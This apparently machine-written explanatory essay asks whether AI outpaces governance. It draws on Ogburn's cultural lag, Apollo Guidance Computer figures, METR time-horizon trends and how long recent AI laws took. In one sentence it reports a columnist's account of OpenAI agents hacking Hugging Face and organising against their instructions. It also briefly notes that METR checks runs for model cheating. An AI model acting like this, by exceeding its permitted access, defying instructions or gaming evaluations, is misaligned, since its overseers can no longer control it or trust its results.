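# Is technology outpacing our ability to govern it, and are people smart enough to keep AI under control?

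## What the argument claims

A common argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is that the technology is advancing faster than laws and public institutions can adapt, and that people are not smart enough to keep it under control. People who make this argument often point out that the computer that guided the 1969 Moon landing was less powerful than any modern phone. The argument has roots in the sociology of the 1920s, and in 2026 it has become an everyday opinion in the United States. It combines claims about speed, institutions, human intelligence and danger, and a person can believe some of them but not others.

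### The argument in 2026

Two opinion pieces in Newsday, a Long Island newspaper, give a fair picture of the argument. *Are we asleep at the AI wheel?* (Richman, 2026) is by a reader who worked on developing the modern microchip. He notes that transistor density has doubled roughly every two years since 1965, estimates that today's iPhone has perhaps a million times the functionality of the mid-century computers that filled whole buildings, and thinks AI is improving at least as fast. On safeguards, he says, humanity is "still at the starting gate". As a sign that developers are losing control, he cites an incident in which agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) built by the company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and organised themselves into teams against their instructions. He finds governments' lack of urgency frightening, but he does not say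 that people lack the intelligence to control AI.

Dobie (2026), in *AI race needs human judgment and restraint*, accepts the same danger but blames a different cause. He was responding to an appeal by the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft for government limits on their own companies. These leaders understand the risk well enough to describe it in public, but Dobie complains that they won't give up the chance of riches and power unless all their rivals do too. His main precedent is nuclear weapons, where treaties and the fear of mutual destruction have "so far" managed the threat.

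Many Americans worry about the pace of AI. In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 US adults. Of these, 64% said AI is developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly". In February the overall figure was 63%, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of registered voters doubt that the federal government can regulate AI properly.

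The share of people who worry that AI will end humanity depends heavily on how the question is worded. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, a wording that makes it easy to report some concern. When YouGov asked about concern that a technology *will* end the human race, the figure was 41%. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 voters in which 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% named AI among their top two issues. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that since 2023 this concern has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals and stayed flat among conservatives. These polls are evidence of what people believe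 about AI, but they are rather weak evidence about AI itself, and they don't address the claim that people are not smart enough to control it.

### Cultural lag and Wilson's remark

The American sociologist William Ogburn set out the underlying idea in 1922 and called it cultural lag. He divided a society's heritage into material culture (houses, factories, machines) and adaptive culture (the laws, customs and institutions through which people adjust to material conditions). Material culture usually changes first, and until the laws and customs catch up, society is in what Ogburn called a period of maladjustment. He thought one could measure this period as the time between the change in conditions and the change in the rules.

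Ogburn tested this on industrial accidents. Under the old common law, an injured worker had to sue and show that the employer had been negligent. That worked tolerably while tools were simple and accidents few. Then railways and factories multiplied the injuries, and from around 1840 courts let employers avoid paying if the worker had accepted the risk by taking the job, had been careless, or had been injured through a fellow worker's negligence. The remedy was workmen's compensation, which pays according to the injury and needs no lawsuit. No American state had such a law in force before 1910, but 42 of the 48 did by January 1922. Ogburn dated the need for these laws to 1850–70 and the adjustment to about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century. He estimated that about 300,000 men died in industrial accidents between 1870 and 1910, assuming the accident rates of the 1910s had held throughout.

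Germany had a compensation scheme in 1884 that Americans could have copied, so ignorance does not explain the delay. Ogburn pointed to more mundane obstacles. Most state legislatures met only every two years. The workers who needed the change were one class among several, and wealthier people would have to pay for reforms of this kind without any special benefit to themselves.

The method's weakness is that somebody has to decide when the law *should* have changed. Ogburn himself granted that any arrangement looks late once someone has thought of a better one. *Cultural lag* nevertheless remained popular from the 1920s through the 1950s, despite sound criticism of its subjectivity, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*. The same difficulty arises with AI, so anyone who calls the rules late needs to say which rules are late and since when.

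The argument's best-known slogan comes from the biologist Edward O. Wilson. During his discussion with James Watson at Harvard's Sanders Theatre on 9 September 2009, the moderator, Robert Krulwich, asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years. According to Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson*, Wilson answered, "Yes, if we are honest and smart." He then added that the real problem is that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology", a combination he called terrifically dangerous.

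Whitney's report in Harvard's student newspaper the next day, *Scientists Recount Their Shared Pasts*, words Wilson's remark slightly differently ("Middle Age institutions") and ties it to climate change and the loss of biodiversity. AI was not the subject. Wilson made the point again in April 2010, in a lecture on biodiversity that the Harvard Gazette (2010) covered. He found fault with emotions and institutions, and his answer treated intelligence as part of the solution. Ogburn had written something similar about human nature. He thought it was much the same as in the last ice age, so modern people resembled cave men trying to live in a city.

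### Four terms

*Governance* here means the laws, regulators, standards, courts, treaties and company rules that shape how people build and use a technology. It includes, for example, a safety rule that a company writes for its own engineers and a court judgment that makes the company pay for damage.

*Institutional capacity* is the authority, expertise, information, money and speed an institution has for governing something. An institution can have plenty of one and lack another. American courts before 1910 had enough authority over industrial injuries but were very slow. In Illinois, a state commission found that only 53% of the injured workers who received compensation got it within two years.

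*Capability* is what an AI system can do, as distinct from how widely people use it or how much harm it causes. Dobie mentions a widespread belief that OpenAI and Anthropic have internal models far more powerful than any they have released. If so, capability has already risen to the level of those models, even though the public has never used them. Conversely, an old model with modest capability can do a great deal of harm if enough people misuse it.

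A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model stops being a frontier model when stronger ones appear, even if it hasn't changed, so a rule written for "frontier models" covers a different set of systems each year unless it sets a fixed threshold.

### The five premises

With these terms the argument comes apart into five claims:

1. AI capability grows very fast.
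2. Institutions change slowly.
3. So the gap between capability and governance widens.
4. The cause is that people are not smart enough.
5. A widening gap ends in loss of control.

In *The Moral Check*, Amin, Zinaida and Ali (2026) make the first three claims: AI development accelerates exponentially, oversight and moral judgment remain "bound to linear processes", and the two diverge. This is a version of what scholars call the pacing problem, the claim that law and ethical oversight change more slowly than the technologies they are meant to govern. Amin and colleagues assert the contrast between exponential and linear change in their opening pages and build on it, but they do not measure it there.

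The word "so" in premise 3 relies on an unstated assumption about how much new governance each advance in capability requires. Capability and governance have no common unit, so their speeds can't be compared directly. Suppose capability doubles every *d* years and each doubling calls for one new round of rule-making. Institutions then face a steady 1/*d* rounds a year, even though capability grows exponentially. If they can finish *k* rounds a year, the backlog grows only when *k* is less than 1/*d*. With a doubling every six months, they would need to finish two rounds a year. But if each doubling needs twice as much rule-making as the one before, no fixed *k* is enough, and institutions eventually fall behind. A general rule that makes companies liable for the damage their systems do might need hardly any revision from one model to the next, while a list of forbidden abilities might need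 it constantly. Someone can therefore accept that AI advances quickly and institutions move slowly, and still doubt that the gap must widen.

Premise 4 is a claim about causes, and one can reject it while accepting the earlier premises. Dobie more or less does this, arguing that the race has outrun its rules because no company is willing to stop alone. Countries face the same problem. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has resisted a slowdown for fear that China would gain an advantage. Even very clever people can face this problem. Ogburn's half-century of delay also suggests a cause other than a lack of intelligence, because Germany had already put the solution into law. The premise is also vague. "People" might mean individual voters, legislators, the engineers who build the systems, or whole institutions,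 and "smart enough" might mean able to foresee what AI will do, understand how it works, or outwit it.

One can also accept premise 4 and reject premise 5. A pessimist about human foresight may expect people to misjudge AI repeatedly but correct each mistake after it has hurt someone. Workmen's compensation came about in roughly that way, after a long lag in which a terrible number of people died. Ogburn thought societies could live through considerable maladjustment, but he also wrote that if material change kept accelerating, lags might accumulate until they ended all at once, in something like a revolution. Whether AI resembles workplace accidents depends on whether its worst failures leave anyone able to correct them, and measuring the rate of progress can't settle that. People could also lose control without the gap between technology and governance widening, if one sufficiently dangerous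 system arrived before the rules to govern it.

### What "reined in" can mean

People who say that AI must be "reined in" may mean any of three things. The simplest is obedience, which means that the system does what its operators tell it to do and stops when they tell it to. Richman's main example is a failure of obedience because, by his account, the agents acted against their instructions.

Obedience does not protect against bad instructions, however. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of Americans worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous agents doing so. A perfectly obedient system would, if anything, make the larger group's fear worse. These respondents seem to want accountability, which means that the people who build and sell AI must answer to somebody outside the company. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI developers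 to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development. Most of the measures on Dobie's list are also forms of accountability: mandatory audits, independent evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block the release of a model it judges unsafe. But accountability does not guarantee obedience, because a company can submit to every audit and still release a system that misbehaves in a way the auditors did not think to test.

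The remaining sense concerns whether society as a whole can still choose AI's overall course, including its pace and uses. Briggle and Mitcham argue in *Cultural Lag* that closing a lag takes a series of decisions about the good life and the ideal society, and is not merely a technical matter of "catching up". A country with obedient machines and law-abiding companies could still fail in this sense if rivalry set a pace that few of its citizens would have chosen. Quinnipiac also asked what American AI companies should do about the pace of development, and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while another 47% wanted them to slow down.

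## The 1969 Moon computer and the modern phone

The comparison between a phone and the computer that guided the first Moon landing is good evidence for the argument's first premise, that technology improves very fast, even though many published versions get the units or arithmetic wrong. It is much weaker evidence that institutions are slow or human intelligence is limited, because a government agency achieved the Moon landing with very little computing power.

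### The Apollo Guidance Computer

Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the Apollo Guidance Computer for NASA, the American space agency. Each landing mission carried two, one in the command module, which stayed in lunar orbit, and one in the lunar module, which landed. Hall, who led the computer's design, lists its specifications in *MIT's Role in Project Apollo* (1972). It weighed 70 pounds, filled about a cubic foot and used 55 watts. Its erasable memory, for work in progress, held 2,048 words of 16 binary digits (bits) each. The programs occupied 36,864 words of fixed memory, which workers made by weaving copper wire through magnetic cores. To change a program, they had to remake the memory.

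The computer's clock ticked 1.024 million times a second (1.024 MHz), according to *The Apollo Guidance Computer* (Miller, 2019). Each memory access took 12 ticks, or 11.7 millionths of a second. An addition took two accesses, or 23.4 millionths of a second, so the computer could do about 42,700 additions a second. The figure of 0.043 MHz that many articles give as its clock speed is almost certainly this rate of addition, which is 1/24 of the actual clock speed.

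The Apollo computer took two to six times as long to do an addition as a typical aerospace computer of its time, though writers also tend to call it state of the art. Baechler (1967), in *State-of-the-Art of Aerospace Digital Computers, 1962-1967*, surveyed 40 such computers and found that a typical one did an addition in 4 to 12 millionths of a second. The Apollo computer's memory, however, was unusually large for the time. In early 1969 the programme rejected a proposal to expand the erasable part from about 2,000 words to 16,000 because, Hall reports, nobody could justify it well enough.

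### The alarms during the landing

Eyles (2004), who wrote part of the landing software, describes in *Tales from the Lunar Module Guidance Computer* what the computer did during the descent. Every two seconds it read the spacecraft's accelerometers, updated its estimate of position and velocity, calculated the thrust it needed, adjusted the throttle and the direction of flight, and refreshed the astronauts' displays. A single long job called SERVICER did all this. Shorter jobs, such as reading the landing radar, could interrupt it, because the operating system always ran the waiting job with the highest priority. An interrupted job kept its intermediate results in one of only eight small blocks of erasable memory.

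On Apollo 11 the computer ran out of processing time. An electrical mismatch made the circuits that reported the angles of a second radar, which the crew needed only for the later rendezvous, send meaningless counting signals at their maximum rate. That was 6,400 signals a second for each of two angles, and each signal used one memory cycle. MIT Instrumentation Laboratory's *Exegesis of the 1201 and 1202 Alarms Which Occurred* (1969), a letter to NASA, calculates that the signals took up 12,800 × 11.72 millionths of a second in every second, or 15% of the computer's time. The programmers had left a margin of about 10%. SERVICER began to miss its two-second deadline, so a new copy started before the old one had finished, and the unfinished copies filled up the memory blocks. When a job needed a block and none was free, the computer raised an alarm and restarted its software, which happened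 five times in under five minutes.

A restart cleared every job and brought back only those the programmers had marked as essential, each from its last saved point. A display that Buzz Aldrin had requested disappeared, for example, and he could ask for it again. An essential job could have a low priority, and SERVICER, on which the landing depended, had the lowest of all. According to the MIT letter, the designers had considered letting the system kill the lowest-priority job but rejected the idea because that job might be crucial. The programmers had decided long before the flight which jobs the computer could drop.

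After the first two alarms, the restarts fixed the problem. In the next phase of the descent, the essential work alone was too much for the computer, and three more alarms came within about 40 seconds. They stopped when Neil Armstrong took over part of the steering, which reduced the computer's load. Meanwhile, Steve Bales, a 26-year-old guidance officer in Houston, had to decide whether the landing could continue, and he said "go". He had recently taken part in a review of the computer's alarms, which concluded that a crew could proceed despite this one unless it came too often or the spacecraft left its planned path.

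The episode also bears on whether people are smart enough to keep AI under control. According to Eyles, engineers had found and documented the electrical mismatch while testing an earlier lunar module, but nobody corrected it. The MIT letter says that some people knew about the radar circuits and many others knew what a 15% loss would do to the landing program, but that they "never got together on the subject". Between them, they knew enough to prevent the alarms. By the date of the letter, 4 August 1969, fifteen days after the landing, MIT had written a software fix and planned joint "what if" sessions for hardware and software staff. MIT responded very quickly, but it was correcting its own program, for one customer, with complete access to the code. A legislature that wants to regulate a private company's AI has none of these advantages.

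### The published ratios

Estimates of how much more powerful a phone is than the Apollo computer range from about 2,000 times to 120 million times. Dark Energy Survey gives the lowest figure by comparing clock speeds, 1.85 billion cycles a second for an iPhone 6s and about a million for the Apollo computer. Fortune (2019) says "millions of times" but doesn't specify what it is measuring.

The computer scientist Graham Kendall made the best-known comparison in an article for The Conversation marking the landing's fiftieth anniversary. The Apollo computer had 32,768 bits of erasable memory, and he compared this with the 4 gigabytes in a typical new phone, which is about 34 billion bits, or 1.05 million times as much. He also wrote that an iPhone has over 100,000 times the processing power, but his own figures (2,490 MHz divided by 0.043 MHz) give about 58,000. That division also compares the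 phone's clock ticks with the Apollo computer's additions. A modern phone has several processor cores, each of which can complete more than one instruction per tick, so even 100,000 may well be too low.

The 120 million figure is wrong. ZME Science calculated that an iPhone 6 carries out 3.36 billion instructions a second, which is reasonable, but then described this as 120 million times faster than the Apollo-era machines. That would mean an Apollo computer carried out only 28 instructions a second. It carried out about 42,700, which makes the iPhone about 79,000 times faster. Cult of Mac repeated both figures, 100,000 and 120 million, although they differ by a factor of 1,200.

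Some tasks give very large ratios between the two machines' speeds. The Apollo computer had no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, which scientific programs usually use to handle very large and very small numbers, so it did its precise navigation sums with slow software routines. Eyles says that multiplying two vectors this way took about 5 thousandths of a second. That calculation involves a total of nine multiplications and subtractions, so the computer did roughly 1,800 of them a second, and the iPhone 6 is nearly 2 million times faster by this measure. The graphics processor in a recent high-end phone can do more than a trillion floating-point operations a second, which would raise the ratio to hundreds of millions. No single ratio is correct, and a ratio means little unless its author says what was compared.

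The pace of improvement is easier to calculate. If a quantity grows by a factor *R* in *T* years, it doubles log₂ *R* times, with an average doubling time of *T* ÷ log₂ *R* years. Kendall's memory ratio amounts to 20 doublings in 50 years, or one every two and a half years. The table applies the same 50-year period to the other figures.

| Comparison | Ratio | Doublings | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
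| Clock speed (Dark Energy Survey) | about 1,800 | 10.8 | 4.6 years |
| Instructions a second, corrected | about 79,000 | 16.3 | 3.1 years |
| Processing power (The Conversation) | 100,000 | 16.6 | 3.0 years |
| Working memory (The Conversation) | 1,048,576 | 20 | 2.5 years |
| Instructions a second, uncorrected (ZME Science) | 120,000,000 | 26.8 | 1.9 years |

Estimates of the ratio differ enormously, but the doubling times they imply differ only modestly. Replacing 100,000 with 120 million shortens the doubling time from 3.0 years to 1.9. The iPhone 6 came out in 2014, so its row should cover 45 years, which would reduce the 1.9 to 1.7. A more recent phone gives a similar result. BGR's *Is An iPhone Actually More Powerful Than NASA's Apollo 11 Computers?* puts the iPhone 17 Pro's memory at about 2.9 million times Apollo's, which over 56 years is a doubling every 2.6 years.

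Comparing the 1969 computer with a modern phone gives only an average rate of progress, so it can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down in between. The comparison also covers hardware rather than AI. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. These time horizons have recently been doubling in months.

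### The computers and people on the ground

*RTOS* (Johnstone, 1969) describes the five IBM System/360 Model 75 mainframes at NASA's control centre in Houston that helped the onboard computer guide the mission. One processed the live mission, a second ran the same calculations in case the first failed, and the others handled simulations and stood by as spares. They tracked the spacecraft by radar, predicted its position up to 40 hours ahead, planned its manoeuvres and computed navigation updates for the onboard computer.

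Each mainframe had a million bytes of main memory and a four-million-byte extension, so the five together had 25 million bytes. Kendall's 4-gigabyte phone has about 170 times as much, which is a big advantage but far less than a million times.

The speed of the mainframes on the ground is harder to establish. In *The power of the Apollo missions in a single Google search*, Manber and Norvig (2012) say that each was about 250 times faster than the guidance computer, which would mean 10 million instructions a second. ZME Science says they could do several hundred thousand additions a second, which would make them only about ten times faster. Manber and Norvig, who worked at Google, also say that one search query takes about as much computing as the whole Apollo programme did, in flight and on the ground. They don't show their calculation, but their comparison does include the ground computers.

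About 400,000 people worked on the Apollo programme, including 4,000 from IBM, according to IBM's *Apollo*. The programme cost about $25 billion in the dollars of the time, and NASA received more than 4% of the federal budget in 1966. The Space Review's *Ghost in the machine* describes a visitor to Mission Control who asked how anyone could have reached the Moon with such a primitive computer. The guide, who had worked on Apollo, replied, "We got lucky." *Ghost in the machine* argues that he should have mentioned the floors of computers below them and the rooms full of engineers nearby.

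The US government was also helping to create the technology. The guidance computer's logic was built from integrated circuits, chips that had only just come on the market when MIT began designing the computer in 1961. According to *Apollo Guidance Computer Activities*, the federal government was their most significant buyer. Raytheon made about 75 of the computers between 1963 and 1969, each with 2,800 chips, for a total of about 210,000 before spares and rejects. A customer of this size could set its own terms, and Hall describes strict quality control in which every sign of failure had to be reported and analysed. NASA could put its requirements into the contract instead of waiting for a law on chip safety.

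### Artemis II and the long interval

No crew travelled to the Moon for more than 53 years after the last Apollo landing in December 1972. NASA then launched Artemis II on 1 April 2026, and four astronauts flew around the Moon and back in ten days, according to the news aggregator Feedbagel.

The flight computers in their spacecraft, Orion, use a processor from 2002, the PowerPC 750FX, which Apple put in laptops until 2005, according to *Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer* (2026). Root Nation's *Computers in Space* explains that smaller transistors need less charge to change state, so a single particle of radiation can more easily upset a newer chip. NASA made the system reliable through duplication. Eight processors work in pairs, and if the two in a pair produce different results, their module stops sending commands. NASA's *Avionics and Software* says the module then resets itself and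 rejoins the others within 22 seconds, and a separate backup computer with independently written software can take over if all the modules fail. The crew can also fly the spacecraft by hand.

Lockheed Martin, which built Orion, says in *The Orion spacecraft that will carry astronauts to the Moon* that the spacecraft's computers are 20,000 times faster than Apollo's. Over 57 years, that is a doubling about every four years, which is slower than most of the phone figures. NASA chose to stay about two decades behind the consumer market because it wanted parts whose faults engineers already understood. An institution's lag behind the newest technology can therefore be deliberate and sensible.

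Money and political purpose are the more likely explanations for the 53-year gap. The Cold War had given the United States a reason to hurry, and by 1975 NASA's share of the federal budget had fallen to about 1%. A shortage of computing power can't explain the gap, because the computers of 1969 were good enough to land people on the Moon and far better ones were available throughout.

American institutions may have become slower as machines have become faster, but the dates of the Moon missions alone don't show it. The United States made its first landing only eight years after President Kennedy's 1961 speech, and after Apollo it took half a century to send another crew even around the Moon. For much of that half century, though, the government was spending its space budget on other things, such as the space shuttle and the space station. A fair test would compare two periods in which it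 tried equally hard to reach the Moon.

### From hardware to institutions

The phone comparison measures change in hardware but not in institutions. Showing that governance has fallen behind would also require figures on governance, for instance how long it took to pass a safety law in 1969 and how long it takes now. Without such figures, a larger gap between the two computers would not strengthen the conclusion about governance.

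More powerful hardware also does not automatically make a machine harder to control. Working memory doubled 20 times between the Apollo computer and Kendall's phone, and people still switch their phones off whenever they like. A phone follows programs that people wrote, whereas an AI model learns much of its behaviour in training and may act in ways its makers did not intend. This is a serious concern, but it is about how AI works, and the Apollo comparison provides no evidence for it.

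Apollo is, if anything, an encouraging example of human intelligence. Its computer was slow even for its day, but people landed on the Moon with it because they had organised a very large number of other people and computers around it. But they had a single goal, lavish funding and control over their machines, so their success is weak evidence that governments can manage a technology that somebody else owns.

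The change in who owns computing power matters for governance. A Model 75 cost $3.5 million in the 1960s, according to ZME Science, and very few organisations could afford one. Owners included universities as well as governments, and Columbia University Computing History records that Columbia got one in 1967. Kendall's phone has more than 800 times the memory of a Model 75. Computing power that once belonged to a few states and large institutions is now in private hands all over the world, so a government can no longer set the rules for it mainly by being the owner or the biggest customer.

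This applies less to the most capable AI. Frontier models run in data centres that only a handful of companies can pay for, so their computing power is still concentrated, and a regulator would have only a few organisations to oversee. Unlike in 1969, private companies control most of that computing power.

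## How fast AI advances and how fast law responds

By the most widely used measure, AI capability has been doubling about every 3.6 months, while recent AI laws have taken one to four years to go from first proposal to first binding duty. So by the time a law takes effect, AI can easily be many times more capable than it was when drafting began. Whether the law is then out of date depends on its wording and on how quickly people start using the new capability.

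### How METR measures a time horizon

AI models' scores on standard tests were rising quickly, but it was hard to tell what the scores meant in practice. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems, therefore proposed a measure called the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

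METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, who have about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times with much the same instructions and tools. A program scores the attempts, and staff look for runs in which the model cheated. Finally METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve has this form:

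P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is *h* × 4^(−1/*β*), which is always shorter than the 50% horizon, *h*. If *β* is 1, for example, it is a quarter as long.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI can complete, though people often take it for the length of time the AI can work on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can also be far from 50% on individual tasks near its horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

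### The November 2026 results

METR first estimated in 2025 that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the doubling time may have fallen to four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

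On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is roughly twice as fast as the seven-month rate, and it means the horizon grows tenfold each year instead of a little more than threefold. January's estimate of the doubling time for the most recent models was even shorter, and METR changed the tasks between the two estimates, so the new figure is not evidence that progress sped up again during 2026.

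Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in early 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) calls this about a working week, but 27 hours is closer to three and a half eight-hour days. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, guessed in January that the figure would be 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, this seemed to her much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The November figure of 27 hours comes from different tasks, but it is quite close to her original guess.

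METR also tested models on work that a computer can't mark. It asked them to design tests of AI for its researchers to use, but the staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are getting better at designing tests, though: METR rated the efforts of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are still too few tasks of this kind to work out a doubling time for judgment.

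### Weak points in the measurements

Measurements are least reliable for the longest tasks. In January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. Faisal reports that the human times in the November set are also mostly estimates. In early 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

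Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every horizon but doesn't affect the growth rate. An error that varies with task length would be more serious. For instance, if METR gave the harder tasks to its best people, their times would make those tasks look too short, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

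A doubling may also mean different things at different points on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. METR estimates a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023) and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), so some of the growth between them presumably came from crossing this easy stretch. But newer models are well beyond it, and their horizons have kept doubling.

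Nearly all the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and checkable answers. Developers can train a model on work like this by automatically rewarding correct answers. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have accelerated in the same way on work that is harder to check. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons there are at very different levels.

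AI does even worse on ordinary office work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own employees' use of AI. He found that the models succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and 9 minutes long at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if AI's performance on real work were simply trailing its performance on the tests, it would be a year and a half behind at the present rate.

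Naam also argues that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict. This objection is more important because, if he is right, 3.6 months is the wrong doubling time for real work. But it rests on only four months of data, and he had to convert scores from a different index into METR's units. OpenAI accepts the general point that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

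Evidence also suggests that progress is speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report on Anthropic from 5 November. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the increase probably came from AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't fully check these findings, and Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence.

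### How long recent laws took

A law's *response time* is the time from its first formal proposal to the day it binds anyone. The response time of the European Union's AI Act was 45 months. The European Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, but it bound nobody until 2 February 2025, when the first bans applied, on practices such as scoring citizens by their social behaviour. The duties for companies that make general-purpose models followed in August 2025. Most of the duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026, but that year the EU postponed them to December 2027 or later.

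American states have moved faster. California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties, was introduced in March 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026 and also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, but the audits don't start until 2028.

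These response times depend on which proposal counts as the first. Wiener had introduced an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Newsom vetoed it that September. Counting from that bill, California took 23 months instead of 12. Parts of a law can also be much newer than its first draft. The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and negotiators added one before they agreed on the final terms in December 2023.

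The US Congress has not passed a comparable law for frontier developers. Instead, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, which required companies to report their largest training runs to the government and needed no vote in Congress. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later. Congress can act fairly quickly on a narrow problem. The Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, was first introduced in June 2024 and signed into law in May 2025. Britain has mostly avoided legislation. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the developers, which is quick to arrange but leaves a company free to refuse.

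### Growth during lawmaking

A simple ratio combines the two speeds. If *T* is the response time and *d* is the doubling time, the number of doublings that take place while a law is being made is

*N* = *T*/*d*

and capability, by this measure, grows by a factor of 2^*N* in the meantime. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, 39 months is nearly 11 doublings, or roughly 2,000-fold growth. At the seven-month rate that METR reported in 2025, the same 39 months is 5.6 doublings, or about 50-fold. The table applies both rates to each law.

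| Law and milestone | Months from proposal | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, entry into force | 39 | 1,800-fold | 48-fold |
| EU AI Act, first bans | 45 | 5,800-fold | 86-fold |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 51 | 18,000-fold | 160-fold |
| California SB 53 | 12 | 10-fold | 3-fold |
| New York RAISE Act | 22 | 69-fold | 9-fold |

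For the AI Act, the last column is probably closer to what happened, because much of the lawmaking took place before progress sped up. The 2,000-fold figure is a projection for a law proposed now that takes as long as the AI Act did. California's law fits the faster rate better. While the state was making it, METR's estimate for the best models rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. That is fivefold growth in nine months, close to the nearly sixfold growth that a 3.6-month doubling time would give.

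Since *N* is an exponent, small changes in the speed of AI progress or lawmaking have large effects. If using AI to do AI research halved the doubling time, growth during a law that takes 12 months would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. Likewise, a legislature that halved its 39-month response time would face 43-fold growth instead of 1,800-fold.

But the largest of these numbers are hard to take literally. If the best horizon today is 27 hours, another 39 months at the current rate would bring it to about 49,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work. METR could hardly time a person on a task that long, so its measure would stop working well before such a law took effect.

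The ratio is also a poor measure of danger. A model whose horizon rises from two hours to four may be no more dangerous if the harmful things it could do take either ten minutes or several months. But a much smaller increase could make a model much more dangerous if it let the model carry out an entire cyberattack that previously needed an expert for one difficult step.

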